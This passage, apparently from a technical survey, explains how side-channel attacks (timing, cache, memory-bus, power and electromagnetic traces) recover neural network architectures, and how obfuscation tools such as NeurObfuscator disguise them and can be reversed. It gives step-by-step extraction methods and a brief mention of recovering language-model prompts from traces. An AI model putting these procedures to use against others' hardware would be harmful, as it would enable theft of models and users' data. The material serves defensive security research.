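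Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can turn every program into a virtual black box. With a virtual black box, anything an attacker could efficiently learn from the obfuscated code, they could also learn by only choosing inputs and seeing the outputs.

Their proof uses two programs built around long secret random numbers, *α* and *β*. Program *C* returns *β* if its input is *α*, and 0 otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as its input, runs it on *α*, and returns 1 if the result is *β*, and 0 otherwise. Someone who has the code of both can give *C* to *D* and get 1, however well the code is obfuscated. Someone who can only try inputs will almost never guess *α*, and so can't tell *C* from a program that always returns 0. The code therefore reveals something that the outputs do not. The full proof combines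 *C* and *D* into a single program.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, and its counterexample is deliberately artificial, so it may still be possible to obfuscate a neural network. A company that only wants to hide the network's layers also doesn't need a virtual black box.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient attacker should be able to tell which of them was obfuscated. For example, a developer could add layers to the small network that leave its output unchanged, then pad the original program to the same length. An efficient attacker could not tell which of the two architectures the obfuscated program came from, which is close to what architecture obfuscation tries to achieve. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*,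 showed that efficient obfuscation of this kind reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. But the known constructions are far too slow for a program that performs millions of multiplications. Even a fast construction would not hide anything that the network's outputs reveal. Flattening, MBA expressions and commercial virtualisation are practical enough to use on at least part of a program, but they have no comparable proof of security.

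## How layer structure leaks through timing, memory and power

However well a developer obfuscates a program, the processor still has to do the network's arithmetic, which takes time, moves data and uses power. Each of these is a side channel, a physical or timing effect of computation that reveals something about it. An attacker who records a trace, or sequence of measurements, from one of these channels while the network runs may be able to work out its layers without reading the program or the model file.

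### Why each layer leaves a mark

Most neural networks run the same operators in the same order for every input, so their traces vary little, and an attacker can average many runs to reduce noise.

The layers also do different amounts of work. The table shows how many multiplications each step of the small network takes, and how many numbers would pass to and from memory if the processor fetched each one only once.

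| Step | Multiplications | Numbers read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convolution | 442,368 | 3,520 | 16,384 |
| 2. Max pooling | 0 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| 3. Convolution | 1,179,648 | 8,736 | 8,192 |
| 4. Convolution | 2,359,296 | 17,440 | 8,192 |
| 5. Addition | 0 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| 6. Max pooling | 0 | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| 7. Fully connected layer | 20,480 | 22,538 | 10 |

Steps 2 and 5 read the same amount of data, but the pooling writes a quarter of what it reads and the addition writes half. Step 4 does twice as many multiplications as step 3, so it should take roughly twice as long. The fully connected layer reads more than any other step and writes only ten numbers.

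Real traces are harder to interpret because a graphics processor (GPU) runs each layer as one or more small programs called kernels, and its software can choose between several ways of calculating a convolution. Two identical layers may therefore produce different traces, and it may be unclear where one layer ends and the next begins.

### What each signal reveals and who can record it

| Signal | What it reveals | How an attacker records it |
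|---|---|---|
| Timing | How long each operator runs | Antenna near the device, or control of its operating system |
| Memory traffic | How much each operator reads and writes; with addresses, also which operators are connected | Probe on the memory bus |
| Cache use | Which blocks of code and data the processor uses, and how often | Program on the same processor |
| Power | Overall activity, including repeated patterns | Probe, or the chip's own sensor readings |
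| Electromagnetic emission | Changes in activity from layer to layer | Probe on the chip, or antenna some metres away |

A competitor who owns the device could try any of these side-channel attacks, but would rarely bother if they could read the model file or use dynamic instrumentation. Side channels matter more when the network runs in protected hardware or on someone else's server.

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) describes Leaky DNN, a 2020 attack on shared cloud machines. The attacker first switches to an older driver to gain access to the GPU's performance counters, which record events such as memory and cache accesses. A spy program then takes turns with the target on the same GPU and reads the counters. The attack is becoming less practical because, according to *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), newer Nvidia chips often disable these counters or restrict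 them to administrators.

Other attacks use the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The attacker fills part of the cache, lets the network run, then times their own reads to find out what the network displaced. *Cache Telepathy* (2020) applies this to matrix multiplication, which libraries split into blocks. If a library handles eight filters at a time, a layer that takes four blocks has between 25 and 32 filters. DeepCache applies a similar attack to networks that a deep learning compiler has optimised.

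Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that both methods rely on particular optimisations, so they work less well when the implementation changes. Newer Intel server processors also organise their caches in a way that hinders some of these attacks. DeepCache is one of only two side-channel attacks in the survey of phone models by Huang and colleagues. They warn that many attacks on such models make strong assumptions about how developers deploy the models.

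### How DeepSniffer turns a trace into layers

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who has one device containing the network, such as a computer from a self-driving car. A successful attack on that device also exposes every other device with the same network. The attacker can measure electromagnetic emissions, or monitor the memory bus and the connection between the main processor and the GPU. The attacker needs only the addresses on the memory bus, so encrypting the data would not stop the attack.

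The attack has five steps, and most later ones follow a similar plan:

1. Generate thousands of random networks and record their traces on an identical device. DeepSniffer used 8,500 networks.
2. Train a sequence model to turn traces into lists of layers.
3. Record the target's trace and run the model on it.
4. Work out how the layers connect.
5. Estimate each layer's dimensions.

For each kernel, DeepSniffer uses the running time, the amounts of data read and written, and the ratio of input to output. With bus addresses, it also uses how far back in the sequence the kernel's inputs come from. These measurements alone are not enough to classify kernels reliably. A classifier that processed each kernel separately misclassified 30 percent on average, and more than half in deeper networks.

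The sequence model does better because some orders of layers are much more likely than others. A fully connected layer, for example, rarely comes straight after a convolution. The method comes from speech recognition, which similarly turns uncertain sounds into likely words. Using context cut the error rate to about a third.

DeepSniffer finds the connections between layers by matching the addresses they write to and read from, as BTD and NeuroDeX do. The network's weights and input picture aren't mistaken for connections, because the network only reads them. In the small network, the addition in step 5 would read addresses that steps 3 and 4 had written, which exposes the shortcut. Without addresses, DeepSniffer can only reconstruct networks whose layers form a simple chain.

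DeepSniffer infers the dimensions mainly from ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into 0. On the GPU tested, ReLU fetched over 98 percent of its input from main memory, so the memory traffic revealed the input's size. Suppose a ReLU followed step 3 and read 8,192 numbers. If the height and width are equal, the shape could be 16 × 16 × 32, 32 × 32 × 8 or 8 × 8 × 128, among others. Step 2 produces a 16 × 16 output, and a convolution with a stride of 1 and suitable padding keeps the same height and width, which suggests 32 channels. But a 3 × 3 filter with one row of padding and a 5 × 5 filter with two would both preserve the height and width. DeepSniffer picks at random from the remaining possibilities.

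### Measuring the mistakes

The usual score for a recovered sequence is the layer error rate (LER). It is the edit distance between the recovered sequence *L* and the true sequence *L*\*, divided by the length of the true one:

LER = *ED*(*L*, *L*\*) / |*L*\*|

For the small network, an attacker might make two mistakes:

- **True sequence:** convolution, pooling, convolution, convolution, addition, pooling, fully connected, softmax
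- **Recovered sequence:** convolution, pooling, convolution, pooling, pooling, fully connected, softmax

Correcting the recovered sequence takes one insertion, for the missing convolution, and one substitution, for the addition misread as pooling. The true sequence has eight layers, so the LER is 2/8 = 0.25. A perfect match scores 0, and a sequence with many extra layers can score above 1. The LER doesn't measure connections or dimensions, so even a score of 0 doesn't mean the attacker has the whole architecture.

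DeepSniffer's layer prediction error rate (LER) was 0.020 for AlexNet and 0.017 for VGG19, two image networks whose layers form a simple chain. With bus addresses, it was 0.040 for ResNet34 and 0.068 for the much deeper ResNet152. NASNet, whose connections are more complicated, had the highest error rate, 0.144.

These results show what an attacker could infer from good measurements, but the researchers emulated the probe with the performance counters of an Nvidia K40 GPU instead of tapping a memory bus. To test the effect of measurement errors, they added random noise to the traces. As the noise rose from 5 to 30 percent of each measurement, the average LER rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. Random interference is therefore a weak defence, though we can learn little from this test about changes designed to make one layer look like another.

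### What the recovered design is worth

Hu, Liang and colleagues also tested whether a slightly wrong architecture is still useful. They used DeepSniffer's results for ResNet18 to build four substitute models, each with different dimensions from the target. They then made adversarial images meant to make ResNet18 give a particular wrong answer.

| Substitute models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixture of network families | 14.6% |
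| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other ResNets | 43.0% |
| Architectures recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

The recovered architectures were almost three times as successful as the best substitutes from other families. They beat other ResNets by a smaller but still large margin. An attacker who guessed the right family would get more than half of DeepSniffer's success rate, and ResNets are a popular choice.

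### How much each signal adds

Li, He and colleagues measured how much each extra signal helps an attacker. They trained sequence models on 6,000 random networks for small images and another 6,000 for large ones. The table also gives the dimension error rate (DER), which is the sum of the relative errors in a convolution's input channels and output channels.

| Signals recorded | LER, small pictures | LER, large pictures | DER, small pictures | DER, large pictures |
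|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.08–0.13 | 0.18–0.30 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.16 |
| Timing and memory traffic | 0.02–0.10 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Timing, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.00–0.01 | Below 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Memory traffic helps most in recovering the dimensions, as expected from the small network, because the amount of data a layer moves depends directly on its size. These results are close to the best case for an attacker, because the researchers used Nvidia's own profiling tool and assumed accurate traces. The scores are also for random networks, and the models without cache counters performed poorly on three well-known networks for large images.

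### Recovering one layer at a time

A trained sequence model may fail on layers that its training data did not cover. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks on small devices, without training such a model. They considered 5,528 possible configurations for a single layer. The first layer's output affects the second layer's trace, so covering two layers would mean recording more than 30 million combinations in advance, which is far too many.

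TPUXtract runs every configuration of the first layer on the chip and keeps the one whose trace best matches the target's. It then fixes that layer and tries every configuration of the second, and so on. The number of configurations to test therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of multiplying with each one. The method was 99.91 percent accurate in tests that included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50.

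This attack requires physical possession of the board. The researchers removed its fan and heat sink, placed a probe over the spot with the strongest signal, and ran their own models on the chip. A competitor could do the same with a purchased board if the board accepts other models.

Shortcuts are harder to recover. An addition leaves a recognisable pattern, but the trace looks the same whichever earlier layer supplies its second input. Leaky DNN reports the same difficulty and suggests that attackers rely on their knowledge of common designs. DeepSniffer has a clear advantage here because it uses memory addresses.

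### Reading a GPU through a wall

Electromagnetic attacks on GPUs used to require a sensor very close to the hardware. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues read a GPU's magnetic signal with a sensor within millimetres of its power cable. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSpy, an attack that works from up to six metres away with a radio receiver small enough to hide in a backpack.

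A GPU's clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio signals whose strength varies with memory activity. ModelSpy learns mostly from memory traces, which are easy to collect and label on the attacker's own GPU, then from a smaller set of radio recordings. In tests on 260 unseen networks and five consumer GPUs, it labelled 97.6 percent of time steps with the correct layer type and got 94.0 percent of layer settings right. Its average LER was 0.14, compared with 0.49 for the earlier magnetic method adapted to the same long-range signals.

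The LER looks worse than the 97.6 percent because it counts every layer equally, whereas the 97.6 percent is measured over time steps, and missing a layer that runs only briefly affects few of them. The test networks processed 64 to 784 pictures at once, which probably made each layer's signal longer and easier to read than it would be in an app processing a single picture.

Walls barely affected ModelSpy's accuracy, but a change of GPU or software framework lowered it considerably. When the attacker trained ModelSpy on one generation of GPU and used it on another, the share of time steps it labelled correctly fell to about 70 percent. It fell to 67 percent when the training networks ran in PyTorch and the target in TensorFlow. An attacker who doesn't know the target's hardware and software would do much worse than the headline figures.

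### Timing inside protected hardware

A TEE prevents other software from reading the network, but it doesn't necessarily hide the timing. Park and colleagues attacked networks inside Intel SGX, a TEE for PCs and servers, by interrupting the program after almost every instruction and recording how long each one took. They matched these times to functions in the inference library, then to smaller blocks of code within each function, and worked out the layers from the order in which this code ran.

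The attack recovered architectures with 97.3 percent accuracy for the Darknet library, 96.4 percent for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6 percent for ONNX Runtime. It needs no physical access, but the attacker must control the operating system, as a cloud provider or device owner could, and know exactly which version of the library the network uses. Code obfuscation might make the version harder to identify, although the researchers assume the attacker has the library's compiled code.

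### Transformers and language models

Most of these attacks target image networks. Language models are usually transformers, which stack many near-identical blocks. An attacker therefore has fewer distinct layers to identify and mainly needs to find the number of blocks and the settings they share.

Chaudhuri and colleagues identified transformers on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, from power and temperature readings that ordinary users can access. The readings cover the whole chip, so they leak information even when a cloud provider divides the chip between customers. Seven readings a second were enough to identify a language model's family 89 percent of the time on average. Within two of the families, the method then identified the number of attention heads (parallel units inside each block) or the number of layers without error.

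The classifier could not describe an unfamiliar design, because it only chose from eight published language models and was trained on 80 recordings of each. It also relied on the stepped pattern that transformers produce. A convolutional network drew a steady 27.5 watts, with no visible sign of its layers. Nvidia told the researchers that cloud operators should turn off these readings for sensitive work.

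ModelSpy comes closer to reconstructing a transformer. It recovered variants of BERT, an older language model, with an average LER of 0.093. Signals from Llama, a newer model, also showed layer patterns, but Xiao and colleagues did not report recovering its architecture. Companies often run the largest models across several GPUs, a setup the researchers leave to future work.

Other recent attacks on language models target users' data. *MoEcho* (2025) uses cache activity and GPU counters to infer prompts and personal details, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovers prompts and generated text from electromagnetic traces. In the second attack, the attacker starts by recording traces from a reference device and labelling them with the model's internal values, so they presumably already know the architecture.

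## NeurObfuscator: changing the hardware trace

Random noise did little to stop DeepSniffer, because a noisy trace still comes from the same layers. NeurObfuscator, a tool that Li and colleagues presented in 2021, changes the work the graphics processor does. It splits, adds and reshapes layers until the trace resembles that of a different network, without changing the network's outputs.

Many earlier defences relied on special hardware. Oblivious RAM, for example, hides which memory addresses a program uses. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on undoing NeurObfuscator's changes, puts the running time with oblivious RAM at about ten times normal. NeurObfuscator instead works on ordinary Nvidia processors. The developer gives it a trained network and a limit on the extra running time, and it returns a compiled program.

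The tool can make eight kinds of change, six of them in the network's description before compilation. The other two affect how the TVM compiler merges operators and how it arranges each operator's loops. Li and colleagues use four of the eight to disguise the sequence of layers, and the other four to disguise each layer's dimensions.

### Disguising the sequence of layers

Layer branching splits one layer into two or four smaller ones. Step 3 of the small network has 32 filters, so two convolutions could apply 16 each to the same input, and the program would then join the results:

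*W* ∗ *X* = Concat(*U* ∗ *X*, *V* ∗ *X*)

Here *X* is the input, *W* the full set of filters, *U* and *V* its two halves, and ∗ means convolution. The tool can also split the input channels into halves *A* and *B*, in which case *U* and *V* are the weights for each half:

*W* ∗ *X* = *U* ∗ *A* + *V* ∗ *B*

This works because each output value in step 3 is a sum of 144 products. The program can add up 72 of them, then the other 72, and then add the two totals. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order may change the result's last digits. The table shows how the split affects the memory traffic of step 3.

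| Operator | Numbers read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolution | 8,736 | 8,192 |
| Each half, split by output channel | 6,416 | 4,096 |
| Each half, split by input channel | About 4,400 | 8,192 |

An attacker would therefore see two smaller convolutions, followed by a step that joins or adds their results.

Layer deepening inserts a layer that passes its input through unchanged. The idea comes from Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, a method for enlarging a trained network without losing what it has learned. In a fully connected network, the inserted layer is an identity matrix. In a convolution with *k* × *k* filters, where *k* is odd, the weight at row *a* and column *b* that links input channel *d* to output channel *m* is

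*U*(*a*, *b*, *d*, *m*) = 1 if *a* = *b* = (*k* + 1)/2 and *d* = *m*, and 0 otherwise

with rows and columns counted from 1. (The NeurObfuscator paper prints the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round.) Each filter has a single 1, at its centre and in its own channel, so it copies the middle pixel. Suppose it covers these values:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |

The result is 1 × 7 plus eight products of zero, which is 7.

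An activation function φ usually follows each layer, so the inserted layer applies it a second time:

φ(*U* ∗ φ(*W* ∗ *X*)) = φ(*W* ∗ *X*)

This holds only if applying φ twice has the same effect as applying it once. ReLU qualifies because it leaves 7 as 7 and turns −3 into 0, which then stays 0. Sigmoid does not, because it turns 0 into 0.5 and then 0.5 into about 0.62. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from training, also changes the result when applied twice, so Li and colleagues insert the new layer before the normalisation. Chen and colleagues instead give the new layer its own normalisation, with settings that cancel the rescaling.

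Layer skipping adds a convolution whose weights are all zero, then adds its output to its input:

*X* + *U* ∗ *X* = *X* + 0 = *X*

The processor still performs every multiplication by zero, so the trace shows a convolution and an addition, much like a real residual connection.

Selective fusion limits operator fusion by letting TVM merge a convolution with only *N* of the simple steps that follow it, such as batch normalisation and ReLU. If *N* is 0, each step runs separately, which adds entries to the trace and reduces the time and memory traffic of the convolution itself.

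### Disguising the size of each layer

Layer widening duplicates some of a layer's output channels and reduces the next layer's weights to compensate. Suppose a layer produces the values 4 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by 3 and 6:

3 × 4 + 6 × 5 = 42

If the developer duplicates the second value and halves its outgoing weight, the result is the same:

3 × 4 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 42

In general, let *g*(*j*) be the original channel that channel *j* of the wider layer copies, and let *c*(*j*) be the total number of copies of that original. For weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ in two successive layers, the new weights are

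*U*₁(*i*, *j*) = *W*₁(*i*, *g*(*j*))

*U*₂(*j*, *h*) = *W*₂(*g*(*j*), *h*) / *c*(*j*)

where *i* is an input of the first layer and *h* an output of the second. All copies of a channel have the same value, and their outgoing weights add up to the original weight, so the second layer's output does not change.

Widening step 1 of the small network by a factor of 1.25 would give it 20 output channels instead of 16, with the extra four duplicating existing channels. The pooling in step 2 handles each channel separately, so the copies stay identical to their originals, and the developer would halve step 3's weights for those four originals and their copies. Step 3 is harder to widen because of the shortcut. The addition in step 5 needs the same channels from steps 3 and 4, so the developer would have to duplicate matching channels in both and then adjust the fully connected layer.

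Kernel widening enlarges a convolution's filters by surrounding them with zeros, and pads the input to match. A 3 × 3 filter becomes a 5 × 5 filter in which 16 of the 25 numbers are zero. The output is unchanged, but step 3 would need 3,276,800 multiplications instead of 1,179,648.

Dummy addition adds an array of zeros to a layer's output one or more times. These additions are harder to find than the ones in a model file because TVM merges them into the preceding layer before the program runs. Their memory traffic then looks like part of that layer, which can mislead an attacker about the layer's size.

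Schedule modification rearranges a layer's loops. TVM's tuning tool, AutoTVM, tries different ways of dividing the loops into blocks and looks for the fastest. In one convolution, it had divided one loop by factors of 4, 8 and 4, and another by 2, 4 and 2. NeurObfuscator sets one factor in each loop to 1 and adjusts the others to keep the product the same, which might give 1, 8 and 16 for the first loop and 1, 4 and 4 for the second. The program does the same multiplications in a different order, so its timing and its use of memory and cache change. Some rearrangements are unusable, and one of the three that Li and colleagues tried on this convolution made it far slower and greatly increased its memory reads.

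### Searching for a good combination

NeurObfuscator can leave each layer whole or split it in one of four ways, and can add a deepening layer, a skipping layer, both or neither. That makes 20 options per layer before counting selective fusion, or about 10²³ combinations for a network of 18 layers. Because there are too many to try them all, the tool uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

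The tool scores each candidate by the average layer error rate of simulated attackers. Li and colleagues trained 15 sequence models as these attackers, five of different sizes for each level of leakage. On undefended random networks, the average error rate ranged from 0.27, with timing alone on large pictures, to below 0.01, with timing, memory traffic and cache counters.

The developer sets a latency budget *B*, the acceptable increase in running time as a fraction of the original. If *T*\* is the original running time and *T* the new one, the aim is to make the average LER as high as possible while keeping *T* below (1 + *B*)*T*\*. A genetic algorithm handles strict limits poorly, so the tool combines both aims in one reward:

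*R* = average LER / [*ε* + ((*T* − (1 + *B*)*T*\*)/*T*\*)²]

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Suppose the original takes 100 milliseconds, *B* is 0.02, and *ε* is 0.001 (a value chosen only for this example). The table shows the reward for four candidates that all raise the LER to 2.

| Running time | Distance from the 102 ms target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 2% under | 1,429 |
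| 102 ms | None | 2,000 |
| 104 ms | 2% over | 1,429 |
| 107 ms | 5% over | 571 |

The formula makes the budget a target instead of a limit. The 104-millisecond candidate exceeds the budget but gets the same reward as the one that adds no time. A developer would prefer the faster one, so penalising only candidates over the budget would suit the stated aim better.

The search represents each candidate as a set of lists, one for each kind of change, with an entry for every layer. It starts with 16 random candidates and proceeds in rounds:

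1. Compile each candidate, run it on the developer's processor and calculate its reward.
2. Choose the better half as parents.
3. Cut two parents' lists at a random point and exchange the ends. If the lists [1, 2, 4, 1] and [4, 1, 1, 2] give the number of parts for each layer, a cut in the middle produces [1, 2, 1, 2] and [4, 1, 4, 1].
4. Add random amounts to the entries of the new lists, then round them to permitted values.
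5. Add the new candidates to the pool and discard the half with the lowest rewards.

The random amounts start large, so the search covers many different combinations, and they halve every four rounds so that it can converge. Scores stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

### How well the layer sequence is hidden

Li and colleagues first measured how much each sequence change slows a single convolution.

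| Change | Operators added | Extra time for that convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Branching into two, by output channel | One convolution, one concatenation | 21–27% |
| Branching into four, by output channel | Three convolutions, one concatenation | 38–49% |
| Selective fusion with *N* = 0 | One ReLU, one batch normalisation | 14–15% |
| Deepening | One 1 × 1 convolution | 39–89% |
| Skipping | One convolution | 70–130% |

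Branching adds several operators but little computation, because the smaller convolutions divide the original work among them. Skipping adds a lot of computation because it inserts a full convolution that contributes nothing to the output. When the search could use only one kind of change and a budget of 2 percent, branching and selective fusion disguised whole networks best. Using all four kinds together worked better than any one alone.

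The main result is for ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. NeurObfuscator raised the attackers' average LER to 2.44 while increasing running time by 2 percent. That LER corresponds to 44 edits (44/18 ≈ 2.44). If every edit corrected an added layer, the attackers would have inferred a network of 62 layers.

A 2 percent increase in running time seems too small for so many added layers. If ResNet-18's layers all took equally long, splitting one of them into four would add at least 38/18, or 2.1 percent, to the total. The search can limit the added time by favouring layers that run quickly. The changes may also cause the attackers to misread the remaining original layers, which adds errors without adding time. The paper does not break down the 44 edits, so it is unclear how much each of these effects contributed.

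Allowing more extra time brought diminishing returns, because the search first uses the effective changes that add the least time. Ahmadi and colleagues report an LER of about 3 for ResNet-18 with 5 percent extra time, so more than doubling the extra time increased the error by only about a quarter.

LER scores are also hard to compare between networks. In tests on small images, VGG-11 and VGG-13 had higher scores than ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, mainly because they have fewer layers. For example, ten added layers give an LER of about 0.9 in an 11-layer network but only about 0.3 in a 32-layer one.

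### How well one layer's dimensions are hidden

For dimensions, Li and colleagues trained a different kind of simulated attacker, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It learned from about 50,000 traces of single convolutions to estimate the numbers of input and output channels. As a formula, the dimension error rate (DER) is

DER = |*c* − *c*\*|/*c*\* + |*j* − *j*\*|/*j*\*

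Here *c* and *j* are the estimated numbers of input and output channels, and *c*\* and *j*\* are the true ones.

The researchers tested a convolution from VGG-19 with 64 input and 128 output channels. They also allowed changes to the layer before it, because the attacker averages two estimates of the 64-channel count, one for the earlier layer's output and one for this layer's input. The table gives the best trade-offs they report for each change used alone.

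| Change | DER | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Widening the earlier layer by 1.25 | 1.20 | 4% |
| Enlarging the earlier layer's filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 | 0.88 | 5% |
| Adding zeros twice | 0.42 | 4% |
| Modifying the schedule | Above 1.0 | 1% |

Schedule modification was the most effective for its cost, although only a few of 100 random attempts produced such high errors at so little cost. The genetic search, which could combine all four changes, did much better. With a 2 percent budget, the attacker estimated 207 input and 93 output channels:

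DER = |207 − 64|/64 + |93 − 128|/128 = 2.234 + 0.273 ≈ 2.51

The input channels account for 89 percent of this score. The output estimate was only 27 percent too low and might still give a competitor a useful starting point. The DER also gives more weight to overestimates, because each one can add any amount to the score, while an underestimate can add at most 1.

| Latency budget | Estimated input and output channels | DER |
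|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64, 128 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 177, 91 | 2.05 |
| 2% | 207, 93 | 2.51 |
| 5% | 225, 92 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 176, 319 | 3.24 |
| 20% | 141, 413 | 3.43 |

These budgets apply to the layer's running time, whereas the 2 percent for ResNet-18 applies to the whole network. Li and colleagues disguised the layer sequence and the dimensions in separate experiments, so they do not report how much doing both would slow a whole network. The estimates may also make an attacker suspicious, because designers usually choose round numbers such as 64 or 128, not 207.

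### What an adaptive attacker might do

The search optimises each disguise against the same simulated attackers used to evaluate it. For networks that process small pictures, the researchers usually used all 15 attackers for both steps. For large pictures, they used only three, all with cache counters, because attackers with fewer signals did poorly even on undefended networks. The paper does not test the finished disguises on other attackers, which might make different mistakes.

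The simulated attackers had also trained only on undefended networks. NeurObfuscator is public, so a real competitor could use it to disguise thousands of networks and train on the results. Ahmadi and colleagues later built an attack based on this idea. However, the simulated attackers' traces contained no noise, which made their task easier.

An attacker can read the trace correctly and still have a high LER. If step 3 of the small network runs as two convolutions of 16 filters, an attacker who reports two such convolutions has described the running program correctly. This still counts as an error because the LER is measured against the original design. Schedule modification, by contrast, keeps the layer's dimensions, so it works only if the attacker misjudges them.

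An attacker who correctly recovers the disguised architecture may find it just as useful as the original. Branching, deepening and widening produce a network that can do everything the original can. Chen and colleagues invented deepening and widening to help developers train larger and better networks. A competitor could train the disguised architecture from scratch and might match the original's accuracy, though the extra layers would make it slower. Li and colleagues left testing this to future work, along with whether the disguised architecture helps an attacker make adversarial examples. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022), in *ObfuNAS*, later found that some architectures disguised with NeurObfuscator's methods were more accurate than the originals after training.

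The changes also protect only against attackers who can see the trace but not the weights. Someone who can read the compiled program's data could search it for filters full of zeros, identity filters and duplicated channels, then remove them. To protect an app on a competitor's own phone, a developer would need to combine NeurObfuscator with some way of hiding the weights.

### Compiler tuning as a defence

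Compilers change a network's trace when they tune it for speed, but Li and colleagues concluded that this tuning is too predictable to disguise the network's design. They ran AutoTVM on one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials, and all three runs produced the same schedule, with very similar timing, memory traffic and cache use. NeurObfuscator therefore modifies the schedules after tuning.

Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Compilation as a Defense*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tuned four networks with up to 500 AutoTVM trials, ran them on an Nvidia A100 and attacked them with DeepSniffer. They measured the attack's success by fidelity, the similarity between the recovered and true architectures on a scale from 0 to 1.

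| Network | Fidelity without tuning | Fidelity after 500 trials | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 40% |
| YoloV4 | 0.222 | 0.126 | 43% |

The percentages overstate the protection, because the attack was already failing before any tuning. DeepSniffer also failed on the language model RoBERTa, which Trawicki and colleagues attribute to operators it could not recognize. The experiments took 83 hours of processor time across all models and settings, but tuning also makes a network run faster, so a developer may want to do it anyway.

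The two findings are compatible because Trawicki and colleagues compared tuned networks with untuned ones, while Li and colleagues compared different amounts of tuning. Tuning can change the trace considerably and still produce the same result each time. An attacker with the same compiler and processor could then tune their own networks and learn what the new traces look like.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer sequence extraction of optimized DNNs using side-channel information leaks*, did much the same for TVM's other optimisations. They report that earlier attacks fail on networks whose operators TVM has merged. Their own attack learns the merging patterns from traces of such networks, then recovers the layer sequence. Ordinary compilation therefore seems to protect mainly against attackers who have trained only on traces of unoptimised networks.

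A developer can get more from the compiler by choosing schedules for secrecy as well as speed. Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *NNReArch*, did this for a neural network accelerator on a programmable chip. Each convolution there emits an electromagnetic signal made up of bursts of activity separated by pauses. Its length is

*M* × (*N* × *w* + *S*)

where *M* is the number of bursts, *N* the number of spikes in each burst, *w* the width of a spike and *S* the length of a pause. The schedule affects all of these, so the developer can use it to make different layers look alike.

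In one example, a layer has 256 input and 256 output channels and produces a 14 × 14 output, while another has 128 of each and produces a 28 × 28 output. Both use 3 × 3 filters, and both need the same number of multiplications:

256 × 256 × 3² × 14² = 128 × 128 × 3² × 28² = 115,605,504

With suitable schedules, the two layers produced similar bursts, and only the pauses differed. Luo and colleagues propose removing that difference by lengthening each of the shorter pauses by about 0.35 milliseconds. They estimate that their method doubles an attacker's effort while slowing the network by 3.06 percent.

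In *Streamlining DNN obfuscation to defend against model stealing attacks*, Sun, Lam and colleagues (2024) rely on scheduling alone to obfuscate networks on graphics processors, whereas NeurObfuscator uses schedule changes only to disguise dimensions. They report protection comparable to the best existing obfuscation in a fraction of the preparation time. Their method needs no simulated attackers, so it does not tailor the disguise to the weaknesses of particular attackers.

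## Reversing trace obfuscation, and stronger replacements

In 2022, Ahmadi and colleagues used NeurObfuscator itself to reverse its obfuscation. Their attack, NeuroUnlock, trains a translation model, like those used for human languages, to recover the original sequence of layers from the obfuscated one.

### How NeuroUnlock learns the disguise

The attacker needs the obfuscation tool and privileged access to the graphics processor that runs the target. The attack has five steps:

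1. Generate 5,000 random networks, record their traces on the same type of processor and train a sequence model to read layers from a trace, as DeepSniffer does.
2. Generate another 2,000 networks and disguise each one with NeurObfuscator.
3. Read the disguised networks' layers from their traces, and pair each result with the original network.
4. Train the translation model on 80 percent of these pairs.
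5. Read the target's layers from its trace and translate them.

The translation model treats each layer as a word. Step 3 of the small network would be "conv2d 16 32 3 1 1", meaning a convolution with 16 input channels, 32 output channels, 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 1 and one row of padding. If NeurObfuscator split this layer in two, the trace would contain "conv2d 16 16 3 1 1" twice, followed by a concatenation. After enough examples, the model can learn that this pattern usually comes from a single convolution with 32 filters.

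On 200 random networks that the model had not been trained on, translation cut the average LER from 0.62 to 0.20. In a ten-layer network, that would mean about two mistakes instead of six. On four standard networks for small images (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32), the average fell from 0.64 to 0.31.

Ahmadi and colleagues then trained the recovered version of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy was 1.4 percent below the original's. But the original reached only 70 percent, whereas Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, trained the larger VGG16 to 91 percent on the same pictures. Fuller training might have changed the gap between the recovered and original versions of VGG-11.

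These results cover only half of NeurObfuscator's changes. Ahmadi and colleagues assumed the attacker already knew every layer's dimensions, so they did not test the four changes that disguise dimensions.

### ReDLock's random choices

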